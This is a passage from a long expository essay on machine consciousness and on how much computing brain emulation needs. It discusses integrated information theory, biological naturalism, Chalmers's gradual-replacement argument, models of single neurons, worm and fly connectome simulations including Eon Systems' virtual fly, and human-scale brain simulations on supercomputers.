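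The estimate does not show that a mind needs little computing, because the number of bits in an answer is a very poor guide to the work of finding it. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, but choosing well can take a great deal of calculation. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to pick one of 1,000 labels, which is about 10 bits, so it uses about 10^8 FLOP per bit. V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP per bit if a token carries about 4 bits, as four letters of English do. A brain also has to work out which 10 bits matter among the billion or so arriving from the senses every second.

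Zheng and Meister consider the brain's size unexplained. A simulated circuit of 2,000 simple neurons reproduces many findings about how monkeys make decisions, but the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister speculate that the prefrontal cortex may need these neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks, as a driver does when glancing from the road to a mirror to a sign.

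The low rate may be more informative about memory. Somebody who learned 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, while the brain's synaptic weights would fill about 60 terabytes. The estimate for learning leaves out anything the brain learns but cannot report, though Zheng and Meister think that is little. Kittens raised among vertical stripes, for example, rewired part of their visual cortex, but the change in what they saw amounted to about 2 bits. A task-matching system might therefore work with much less memory than the brain has, but an emulation could not, because nobody knows how to separate those few gigabytes from everything else the synapses store.

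### Integrated information theory

Tononi and Boly base their reply about rich experience on integrated information theory, which Tononi developed. According to this theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causes and effects, not on what it computes.

The theory starts from properties that its supporters think every experience must have: it exists for whoever is having it, it is one particular experience, it is a single whole with definite limits, and it has a structure. Tononi and Boly ask what a physical system would need to have the same properties. They conclude that its parts must affect one another so that the whole has causal power over itself that the parts do not have separately. Φ (phi) measures how much of this power the system would lose if it were cut into parts. Two unconnected circuits taken together have a Φ of zero. Where several overlapping sets of parts have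 some Φ, only the set with the most is conscious.

Conscious experience does not depend on the number of parts. The cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute nothing to experience. Supporters of the theory attribute this to the cerebellum's wiring, which they describe as many small modules that hardly affect one another.

Systems with different wiring can do the same job. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Three different circuits can count the coins and always open the gate at the same moment, but their internal causes and effects differ. According to the theory, any experience they might have would differ too.

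Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this reasoning to a computer. They compared a small system of on/off units with a basic stored-program computer, built from the same kind of units, that simulated it perfectly. In a system like the first, one unit can directly switch another on. In the computer, the memory cells representing those two units do not act on each other. The processor reads one cell, looks up the rule in memory, and writes the result to the other cell, using the same circuits for every rule.

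The computer and the system it simulated turned out to have different causal structures. Tononi and Boly write that the computer "disintegrates" into many small modules, each with a trivially small causal structure. These modules stay largely the same whatever the computer is simulating, and the result holds for computers of any size. So if the theory is right, running a perfect emulation of a human brain would not make a supercomputer conscious, however fast it was, because the limitation is in its wiring.

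The neuroscientist Christof Koch, another supporter, compares the causal power behind consciousness to gravity in Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?*. An astronomer can simulate a black hole on a laptop without getting sucked in, because the program calculates gravity but does not produce it. Koch thinks engineers would therefore have to build consciousness's causal power into the hardware. He notes that a transistor usually connects to a handful of others, while a cortical neuron connects to tens of thousands.

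Under the theory, consciousness does not require biology. Koch writes that a neuromorphic computer, one with circuits organised like neurons and synapses, could be as conscious as a person. But a machine would not qualify just by being called neuromorphic. Some neuromorphic machines use small conventional processors, each of which simulates many neurons in turn, and by Findlay and colleagues' reasoning such a machine would probably break up into modules as well. The safest design would give every neuron its own circuit and every synapse its own physical connection. A whole brain would need about 10^11 circuits and at least 10^14 connections.

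In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked the theory by showing that some very simple structures, such as large grids of identical parts, could have a very high Φ. He thought it absurd to call them conscious. Tononi and Boly accept that grids can have a high Φ but reply that intuition is a poor guide here. They add that much of the cortex at the back of the brain, where they locate experience, is organised like a grid. That similarity makes the result less strange, but it does not show that a grid outside a brain would feel anything.

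The unfolding argument is more damaging. For any system with loops, an engineer can in principle build one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Under the theory, the second system has a Φ of zero. But researchers test theories of consciousness mainly by comparing brain activity with what people report, and the two systems would make the same reports, so no such test could show that only one was conscious. Tononi and Boly answer that the argument assumes consciousness is a matter of behaviour. They want to test the theory on people, who know that they are conscious, and then extend it to machines. This position is consistent, but the extension to machines would still rest on the theory alone. The tests on people are not settled either, as a 2023 contest between this theory and its main rival gave partly conflicting evidence about which brain areas matter.

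### Living tissue

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a different reason for doubting that computation is enough. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate, and concludes that a conscious machine would have to be very different from today's AI.

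One of Seth's reasons is that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. A computer can run the same program on different chips, but a neuron also has to stay alive, and its signalling depends on the same chemistry that keeps it alive. He also thinks feelings are rooted in the brain's control of the body, which includes keeping blood chemistry and temperature within safe limits.

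If Seth is right, experience may depend on chemistry that modellers leave out because its only role is to keep cells alive. Simulating that chemistry at 10^25 FLOP/s would not help, because a simulated cell takes in no food and has no risk of dying.

The weak point in biological naturalism is the inference that only living things can be conscious because all known conscious beings are alive. All known conscious beings are also made largely of water, but few people think water is essential to consciousness. Biological naturalists still have to show which feature of life produces experience and why an artificial system could not have it. A machine that maintained and repaired its own parts might have some of the features of life, and Seth considers conscious AI more plausible as machines become more like living things.

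### Gradual replacement and the functionalist case

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument on the other side. According to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023), he spent a chapter of his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* arguing that artificial consciousness is possible. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with tiny chips. Each chip receives the same signals as the old neuron and sends the same signals at the same times. The rest of the brain works as before, so the person behaves normally throughout and, if asked, says that everything looks and feels as it always did.

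If chips can't support experience, a person whose neurons were replaced with chips one by one would lose it either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion ended a full inner life. If experience faded, the person would at some stage see only a faint pink while sincerely reporting bright red, even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that experience would stay the same.

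The argument assumes that a chip can copy everything a neuron does to other cells. If dendrites and slow chemical signals matter, the chip has to reproduce their effects too. It also has to work in real time, because its neighbours are still living cells.

Integrated information theory is compatible with this version of the story, provided that each chip keeps its own physical connections. The disagreement begins when one central computer takes over the work of many chips. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against the theory's conclusion about computers. The theory implies that as the computer takes over more neurons, the person's experience will eventually break up, even though their behaviour and reports never change. Tononi and Boly accept that a system's behaviour need not match its experience, so the argument doesn't refute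 them, but it shows that they must also accept that a person could lose all experience and go on describing it in detail.

Functionalists also answer Koch's black hole comparison by pointing out that although a simulated storm is not wet, a simulated calculator really adds, because adding is a matter of following the right steps. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like adding. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation can't settle this. Someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to name what it lacks.

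Kanai and Ma do not think that matching outputs is enough, and they show why with a tiny example. A system has two stored values, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u and updates both values:

new x = y

new y = 1 if x and u differ, otherwise 0.

The machine's output is x. One way to build it is with two registers (small memory cells) that it overwrites at every step. Another is to lay the steps out in a row, with a new pair of parts for each step and no loops. A third is to store the right output for every possible series of inputs in an enormous table. All three give the same outputs, though the second works only for as many steps as it has pairs of parts.

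The machines respond differently when somebody interferes with them. In the first machine, holding y at 1 keeps x at 1 from the next step onwards. To do the same in the second machine, an experimenter would have to hold a separate part for every step. The table has no part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma argue that a conscious machine would have to match the brain's responses to this kind of interference, as well as its outputs. A film of brain activity or a connectome stored in a file would not meet this requirement.

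They leave open whether an ordinary computer running an emulation would pass. The answer depends on whether the patterns in its memory count as real parts of the machine, with effects of their own. Changing a stored value changes what the emulation does next, which suggests that they do. Findlay and colleagues instead count the physical circuits that store and move the value. Kanai and Ma prove that a machine with the same causal organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious if consciousness depends only on that organisation, but this doesn't settle the question. They acknowledge that their result follows almost directly from their definitions.

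### Looking for indicators

Researchers who want to assess existing machines can't wait for this dispute to end, so in 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors took functionalism as a working assumption and reviewed the leading scientific theories compatible with it. They listed indicators, features that a conscious system should have if one of the theories is right, and checked AI systems for them (Simon and Long 2023, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*).

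One of those theories is global workspace theory, the main rival of integrated information theory. It compares the mind to a theatre with a small stage. Separate processes for sight, hearing, language and so on compete for the stage, and the brain broadcasts the winning content to all the others. According to the theory, this broadcasting makes the content conscious. An engineer can check a machine's design for specialised modules, a shared space with limited room, and a way of sending the contents of that space to every module. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it seems possible to build these features into conventional computers.

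These indicators set no minimum speed or size, so a small program could have a workspace that a system running at 10^18 FLOP/s lacks. Some people see this as a weakness, because the approach might count a very simple program as conscious. Butlin and Long's group treated each indicator as evidence for consciousness, not proof of it.

*AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, reports that the group found no obvious technological barriers to conscious AI under a wide range of mainstream theories. It also shows how widely experts disagree. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, and in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI systems were already conscious.

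The three main views give different verdicts on the machines that somebody might build:

| Machine | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-matching system on ordinary chips | depends on its internal design | no | no |
| Detailed brain emulation on an ordinary supercomputer | probably yes | no | no |
| Artificial neurons with their own circuits and brain-like connections | probably yes | possibly yes | no, unless it is also alive in the relevant sense |
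| Human brain tissue grown in a laboratory | depends on how it is organised | possibly yes | possibly yes |

The last row separates experience from ability most clearly. Tononi and Boly suggest that laboratory-grown tissue organised internally like the back of the cortex might become highly conscious, even with no senses and no way to act. It could not pass any test of intelligence, and its FLOP/s could not be used to determine whether it was in pain.

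## How much detail a working model needs: evidence from single neurons and small brains

Low estimates of the brain's computing needs assume that modeling a neuron takes only a few operations per spike, while high estimates assume it takes more. Researchers can test this on single cells by finding the smallest program that predicts when a neuron will fire. They can also build simplified models of very small nervous systems, such as those of worms and flies, and compare the models with the animals.

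### A deep network that copies one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to copy a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, a large and heavily branched type of cortical neuron. The model had 12 kinds of ion channel. The team sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes. The networks learned to predict the model's output from the same input spikes, in steps of one millisecond.

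In a trial run, the team copied an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses using just one artificial unit between input and output. The pyramidal cell was much harder to copy. The team tried many ordinary networks before finding one, with seven layers of 128 channels each, that explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the necessary depth at five to eight layers and reports that the network also worked on inputs very unlike those it had trained on.

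Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond both to a neurotransmitter and to the local voltage. Because of them, the effect of a spike at one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses and can last for tens of milliseconds, which a single synaptic weight can't represent. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it equally well.

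The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters. At two operations per parameter, a thousand times per second, one neuron needs

2 × 10,000,000 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s,

and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21. That is 20,000 times Carlsmith's highest allowance for working out when neurons fire. It is also about twice as many operations as an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts, by the Landauer calculation, so neurons are very unlikely to be doing that much work themselves. Beniaguev and colleagues called the network's size an upper bound, because a much smaller one might exist that their training had failed to find.

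### Smaller copies of the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same recordings to train a much smaller model with about 20 memory units, each holding a number that slowly fades. Every millisecond, a small network updates these memories by combining them with the incoming signals. In a version called Branch-ELM, the model first adds up the inputs on each of 45 stretches of dendrite, and only the 45 totals go into the small network.

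The team scored each model by how well it distinguished milliseconds with a spike from milliseconds without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Following the earlier work, they counted 0.991 as good enough. The compute estimates below assume that a program uses every parameter once per millisecond, at 2 FLOP each.

| Model of the pyramidal cell | Parameters | Score | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
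|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10^18 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^17 |

A different network modeled the same cell with less than a thousandth of the parameters, so the original figure of 10 million mostly reflected a poor choice of network.

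A program can run the Branch-ELM with even less computing, because about 4,500 of its 8,104 parameters are synaptic weights, which are needed only when a spike arrives. The other 3,600 or so take about 7 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. The cerebellum's small neurons probably take far less computing to model than a pyramidal cell, and the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. That is at the top of Carlsmith's range for neuron firing and 100 times his central estimate for the brain.

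Spieler and colleagues found that the ELM neuron needed 10 to 20 memory units, and that it did much worse without the hidden layer that lets signals from different branches affect one another. Within a branch, simple addition was enough, which is close to Amodei's suggestion that each branch might add its inputs and do one short calculation. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron's low score may partly reflect a training problem, since the fitted model seems never to have reached its firing threshold. But an ELM neuron with one memory unit and plain addition, which has no such threshold, scored only 0.926.

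*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) reports a similar result for a cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A model of the cell body alone could not reproduce the voltage of a fully detailed model until the researchers added a small network that learned the currents arriving from the dendrites.

### What a high score can hide

A model can score 0.991 and still predict far more false spikes than real ones. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 empty milliseconds for each one with a spike. A model that caught every spike but also predicted spikes in 1% of the empty milliseconds would score at least 0.99, with about ten false spikes for every real one.

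Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found an error that this kind of score doesn't reveal. They simulated a hippocampal neuron with 2,200 inputs, timed as they might be in an animal running around a track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in voltage below the firing threshold. But it consistently failed to predict spikelets, the small bumps in the cell body's voltage that follow a spike in a dendrite. Spikelets strongly influence when the cell fires, so the model was least accurate at the moments that mattered most for predicting firing. To predict spikelets, the model needed extra units that could respond briefly and then switch off, with inputs grouped as they were on the dendrites. The resulting model was more complicated, but still far smaller than a ten-million-parameter network.

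All these programs copy detailed neuron models, which are themselves programs. Carlsmith points out that nobody knows how accurate those models are, because researchers can't yet record the full pattern of inputs arriving at a living neuron's dendrites. Some dendritic effects appear only when inputs arrive close together in time and place, and the random inputs in Beniaguev's experiment would rarely have triggered them. The detailed models also leave out most of the cell's chemistry, so even a perfect copy of one couldn't show whether that chemistry matters.

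Human neurons may need larger models than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that networks like Beniaguev's copied the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tested. Human pyramidal cells have larger dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. However, a better choice of network gave a thousandfold reduction for the rat cell, and the same may be possible for human cells.

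Researchers may not need a separate model for every neuron either. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) describes a single fast model shared by all the modelled human neurons of one genetic cell type. Sharing would save a lot of memory, since a machine could store each type's parameters once and store only the synapses and current state for each neuron.

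### A few complex neurons or many simple ones

The designers of a task-matching system can choose how complicated to make its units. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested this choice in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* by building networks of ELM neurons with a fixed total number of parameters, so a network with more complicated neurons had fewer of them. The networks had to add pairs of spoken digits or predict the next character in Wikipedia articles.

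On both tasks, the best networks used neurons of intermediate complexity. When the team quadrupled the parameter budget for the Wikipedia task, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25. This is some evidence that the brain's complicated neurons are an efficient design, but it doesn't rule out simple units doing the same work. Adding more simple units also improved performance, and the networks were tiny compared with today's language models.

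### Why the worm's wiring map was not enough

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Something other than computing power has held modellers back. Even if every neuron needed its own ten-million-parameter network, simulating all 302 would take 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 6% of the peak speed of one V100 chip.

The main problem is that the map leaves out most of the numbers a model needs. It shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong the synapses are or whether they excite or inhibit. Modellers usually estimate strength from the number of synapses, and infer from the neurotransmitter whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltages rise and fall smoothly, so a modeller has to know how each cell responds over a range of inputs.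 The map also doesn't show the effects of neuropeptides, which can act on neurons without a synapse between them.

Recording the worm's neurons is not enough to show how they affect each other. If two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other, or both may be responding to a third. To tell which, an experimenter has to switch one of them on or off and watch the other. Researchers can do this with light in genetically altered animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do it systematically for the whole worm. With 302 neurons there are about 91,000 ordered pairs to test, and the results could change with the animal's condition.

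BAAIWorm, a detailed model of the worm's neurons involved in sensing and movement, controls a simulated body in a simulated environment (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*). But no model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. The history of attempts to model the worm is good evidence that a wiring map and a fast computer are not enough to simulate it. That history doesn't support the highest FLOP/s estimates, because the missing numbers might fit into quite simple equations once measured.

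### A fruit fly brain without a body

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, taken from FlyWire, a map of one fly's brain. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter, which software predicted from microscope images.

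The model starts with no training in how to behave. The researchers switch on a set of sensory neurons and see which others fire. When they switched on neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding, according to the paper's summary quoted in ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). The model also reproduced part of the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

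These results support the low estimates more directly than any result from the worm. Each simulated neuron takes perhaps 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s and has no dendrites or cell chemistry, yet the model found the right cells among 140,000. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses with short paths from sensation to movement. *Connectomes*, a review of what researchers can do with wiring maps, warns that errors in the predicted neurotransmitters carry over into the simulation. It also suggests that such models can predict the behaviour of groups of neurons but not of single cells.

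Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, fixed its connections according to the wiring map, and set the unknown values by training it on a visual task. The trained network could predict activity across the cells that detect motion. This suggests that a wiring map and knowledge of what a circuit is for can partly replace measurements of each cell. The method works less well when nobody knows what the circuit is for.

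### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had connected his brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, walks on and starts eating. Eon also claimed in the announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure can only apply to the circuits the researchers tested, since the model covers a small part of what a fly does.

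A few days later, Eon Systems gave a more cautious account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Every 15 milliseconds, a program passes information between the brain model and a virtual body with 87 joints. Simulated sugar on the legs or mouth activates the model's taste neurons, and simulated dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns it into instructions for the body.

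The engineers had to supply much of what happens between brain and body:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | the FlyWire map |
| How strongly touch or taste drives sensory neurons | set by hand |
| How far command neurons change speed or turning | set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, with little effect on behaviour so far |
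| Escape from approaching objects | not yet connected to the body |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and Eon Systems' program reads only a handful of them. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for a demonstration, but the brain model mostly selects among movements that other software generates. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

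### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic walk proves little about the brain model behind it. They used a model of the worm's 302 neurons to control a simulated fly's body, although worms have no legs. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network, trained on recordings of walking flies, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically.

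All the learning took place in the separate network, which used the worm's neurons only as a source of varied activity. Brunton's team argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well, but they didn't test one. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked for that comparison and for one with the worm's connections shuffled. One reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits might have contributed something, because both crawling and walking need a steady rhythm.

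In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that a random network attached to the fly body might walk as well as Eon's fly does, and that Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu partly agreed, and said he would prefer to call the system a digital twin or an embodied model.

A trained controller can make a body walk even with the wrong brain, so the criticism of the walking is strong. It is weak against Shiu's earlier results, because the 2024 model used the fly's wiring to predict which neurons are needed for feeding, without help from a trained controller.

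### Maps of the brain and nerve cord

A fly's legs depend heavily on its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. The FlyWire map doesn't include the cord, but newer maps do. A team led by Stuart Berg mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map of an adult fly's brain and cord together. It shows that the neurons controlling a body part are influenced mostly by sensors in the same part. Longer connections link these local loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation supervise them.

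With the cord included, modellers could replace Eon's walking controller with the fly's own circuits. Sarah Pugliese and colleagues have already used simulations of fly wiring to identify a circuit that generates a walking rhythm. With a male map, researchers can also compare the sexes and test whether known differences in wiring predict differences in behaviour. But modellers would need more than wiring maps. They would also need the strengths of the connections, and realistic muscles and sensors.

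### The effect of leaving out plasticity

The synapses in Shiu's model never change, so activating the same sugar-sensing neurons a thousand times will not weaken the model's response, and nothing that happens in between will alter it. A real fly responds differently when it is hungry, full or ready to mate, and it can learn that a smell predicts food or danger. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing from its fly.

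This matters less for a one-second reflex than for behavior that depends on the animal's past. A model with fixed synapses can hold a new memory only briefly, as activity circulating among its neurons. It could therefore pass every test of feeding and grooming and still lack the ability to learn by changing its synapses, which accounts for a large and very uncertain part of Carlsmith's estimate. The single-neuron copies also leave out this kind of learning. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning would change only the input connections of their network, but they didn't test this.

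A fly model that used 100 FLOP on each of its 50 million connections every millisecond would need 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply. The obstacle is that a wiring map records a single moment, so it doesn't show which connections were changing, how quickly, or in response to what. Two flies could have had the same wiring when they died but followed different rules for changing it.

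### Testing one level of detail at a time

Researchers could test the low estimates against the high ones by building several models of the same nervous system that differ only in their amount of detail. The simplest would have leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Later versions would add dendrites, then chemical signals, then some of the chemistry of synapses, following the levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom described. Each version would be built with and without plasticity. The fly's brain is small enough for this. A model of it needs about 10^9 FLOP/s with the simplest neurons and about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with a ten-million-parameter network for every neuron, and supercomputers can supply both.

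The models would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody had used to build them, such as silencing a particular neuron or teaching the fly to prefer a new smell. Otherwise the detailed versions could score better just because they have more numbers to adjust. Testing versions with shuffled wiring would show how much the wiring map contributes to the predictions. The models couldn't be expected to match every spike, because in a simulation that Carlsmith cites, adding one spike among millions changed the whole network's firing pattern within half a second. A fairer standard is whether a model's responses differ from a fly's by more than the fly's own responses differ from trial to trial.

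If the simplest model neurons with a good plasticity rule met that standard, and extra detail brought no improvement, the case for a few operations per spike would be much stronger. If predictions kept improving as the models gained dendrites and chemistry, an emulation would need more computing, and modellers could use the size of the improvements to decide where to stop adding detail. A system that only had to match the brain's performance on tasks might still not need that detail.

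Nobody has the data for this experiment yet. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, but such records are extremely rare. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A clear result in flies would also have to be repeated in a piece of mammalian cortex, where pyramidal cells have many more synapses and the NMDA receptors that made the cell Beniaguev modeled hard to copy.

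## Human-brain-scale simulations on supercomputers

Researchers lack a wiring map of the human brain like the one they have for the fly, and they lack the experiments that let them test fly models. Several teams have nevertheless built very large models, filling in most of the connections at random. Two of these models, both from China, have 86 billion neurons, the usual figure for a person. They are good evidence of how well today's computers can run a network of that size, but much weaker evidence of how a brain works.

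### Early runs and the quarrel over a cat

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich used 27 processors to simulate a network of 10^11 neurons, about as many as in a human brain, and almost 10^15 synapses. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, a real-time factor of about 4.3 million. The synapses did not fit in the machine's memory, so his program repeatedly regenerated them, much as CerebroSim does now.

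In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion simple spiking neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more of both than the group estimated for a real cat. It ran on 147,456 processors of a Blue Gene/P supercomputer and took about 640 seconds to simulate one second of activity, with each neuron firing once per second on average. The wiring followed published statistics about the cortex, and the synapses could change with activity.

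Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project also used IBM machines, wrote an open letter to the company calling the claim a hoax. He objected mainly that IBM's simulated neurons were single points with no dendrites or realistic ion channels, and that connecting many such points does not produce a cat's brain.

Markram was right that the network did nothing a cat does, and headlines about a simulated cat brain were misleading. But IBM was counting neurons, while Markram cared about the detail in each one. The simulated piece of rat cortex that his own project published in 2015 was far more detailed but had only about 31,000 neurons, one fifty-thousandth of IBM's total. Later work on the fly suggests that his main criticism should have been about how IBM's neurons were connected, not how simple they were. Shiu's model of the fly brain also uses point neurons, yet it correctly predicted which cells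 a fly needs for feeding, because its connections were mapped from a real fly, which IBM's were not.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the simulator NEST on Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons connected by 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity on 82,944 processors took about 40 minutes, or 2,400 times as long as real time. The team connected the neurons at random and presented the run as a test of the software and the machine. They did not claim to have learned anything about the brain.

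Both of these older simulations included plasticity in at least some synapses. The much larger ones that followed left it out.

### Fudan's digital brain

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai was the first of the two Chinese teams to reach 86 billion neurons. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, which a journal published in 2024. The model ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, so each GPU handled about 6 million neurons. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with random noise added to their inputs.

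The wiring comes from brain scans of one man, the paper's senior author. The team divided his brain into 23,863 small blocks called voxels and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A diffusion scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the movement of water along them, gave the chance that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. Within each voxel of cortex, the team arranged the neurons in layers according to general anatomical data.

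The scan found connections between only 0.72% of voxel pairs, or about 4 million, so about 4 million measured numbers determine the long-distance wiring of the whole model. Connections between individual neurons were assigned at random. A diffusion scan also can't show which way signals travel along a bundle of fibres.

Most of the model's neurons have few connections. The cortex has 16.3 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 inputs each, while the cerebellum has 69 billion with 100 each. Together with the smaller regions, that makes 23.9 trillion connections, half the published total of 47.8 trillion synapses. The team may have counted each connection twice, once for each receptor type, because the model has two types of receptor for excitation and two for inhibition. Even the larger total is about a twentieth of the 1,000 trillion synapses that *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper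 on the same platform, gives for a real brain.

The speed of the simulation depended on how often the neurons fired:

| Average spikes per second | Computing time for one second of activity |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65 seconds |
| 15 | 78.8 seconds |
| 30 | 118.8 seconds |

Firing rose more than fourfold from the first row to the last, but computing time less than doubled. A straight line through those two points suggests that the model would need about 49 seconds even if no neuron fired. The program would still have to update every neuron a thousand times per simulated second. All three firing rates are far higher than Peter Lennie's energy calculation allows for the cortex. More realistic rates would therefore speed up the model somewhat, but it would probably still run at least about 50 times slower than real time.

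The Fudan team compared the model with functional MRI, a scan that measures activity in each voxel slowly and indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When the man was resting, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the program kept adjusting the strength of the model's synapses to make its signals follow the recording, so the score mostly shows that the model has enough adjustable numbers to fit the data.

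In a second, harder test, the man looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The team worked out an input for the model's primary visual area from his scans, not from the pictures themselves, then kept the resting settings everywhere else and let the activity spread. The correlation was above 0.98 in the visual area, which the team had fitted, but averaged 0.53 across the brain. It was higher in regions with more connections to the visual area, which suggests that the scanned wiring carried some useful information. A separate statistical program then used the model's activity to predict the man's ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

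Neither test needed 86 billion neurons. The Fudan team fitted the settings on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then used them to build the full-sized network. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks built this way give highly consistent scan signals. This consistency helps with the fitting, but it also means a match with functional MRI can't show that the full number of neurons matters.

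They acknowledge several other omissions, including learning and differences in how long spikes take to reach their targets. They attribute the low number of inputs per neuron to limits on memory access and communication.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions took Markram's side of the old argument and used their computing power to model neurons in detail. Their model of a mouse's cortex, announced in November 2025, has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. The neurons have branching dendrites, and the program simulates how electrical signals travel along their membranes. According to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*, the data came from the Allen Institute's catalogues of cell types and of connections between regions.

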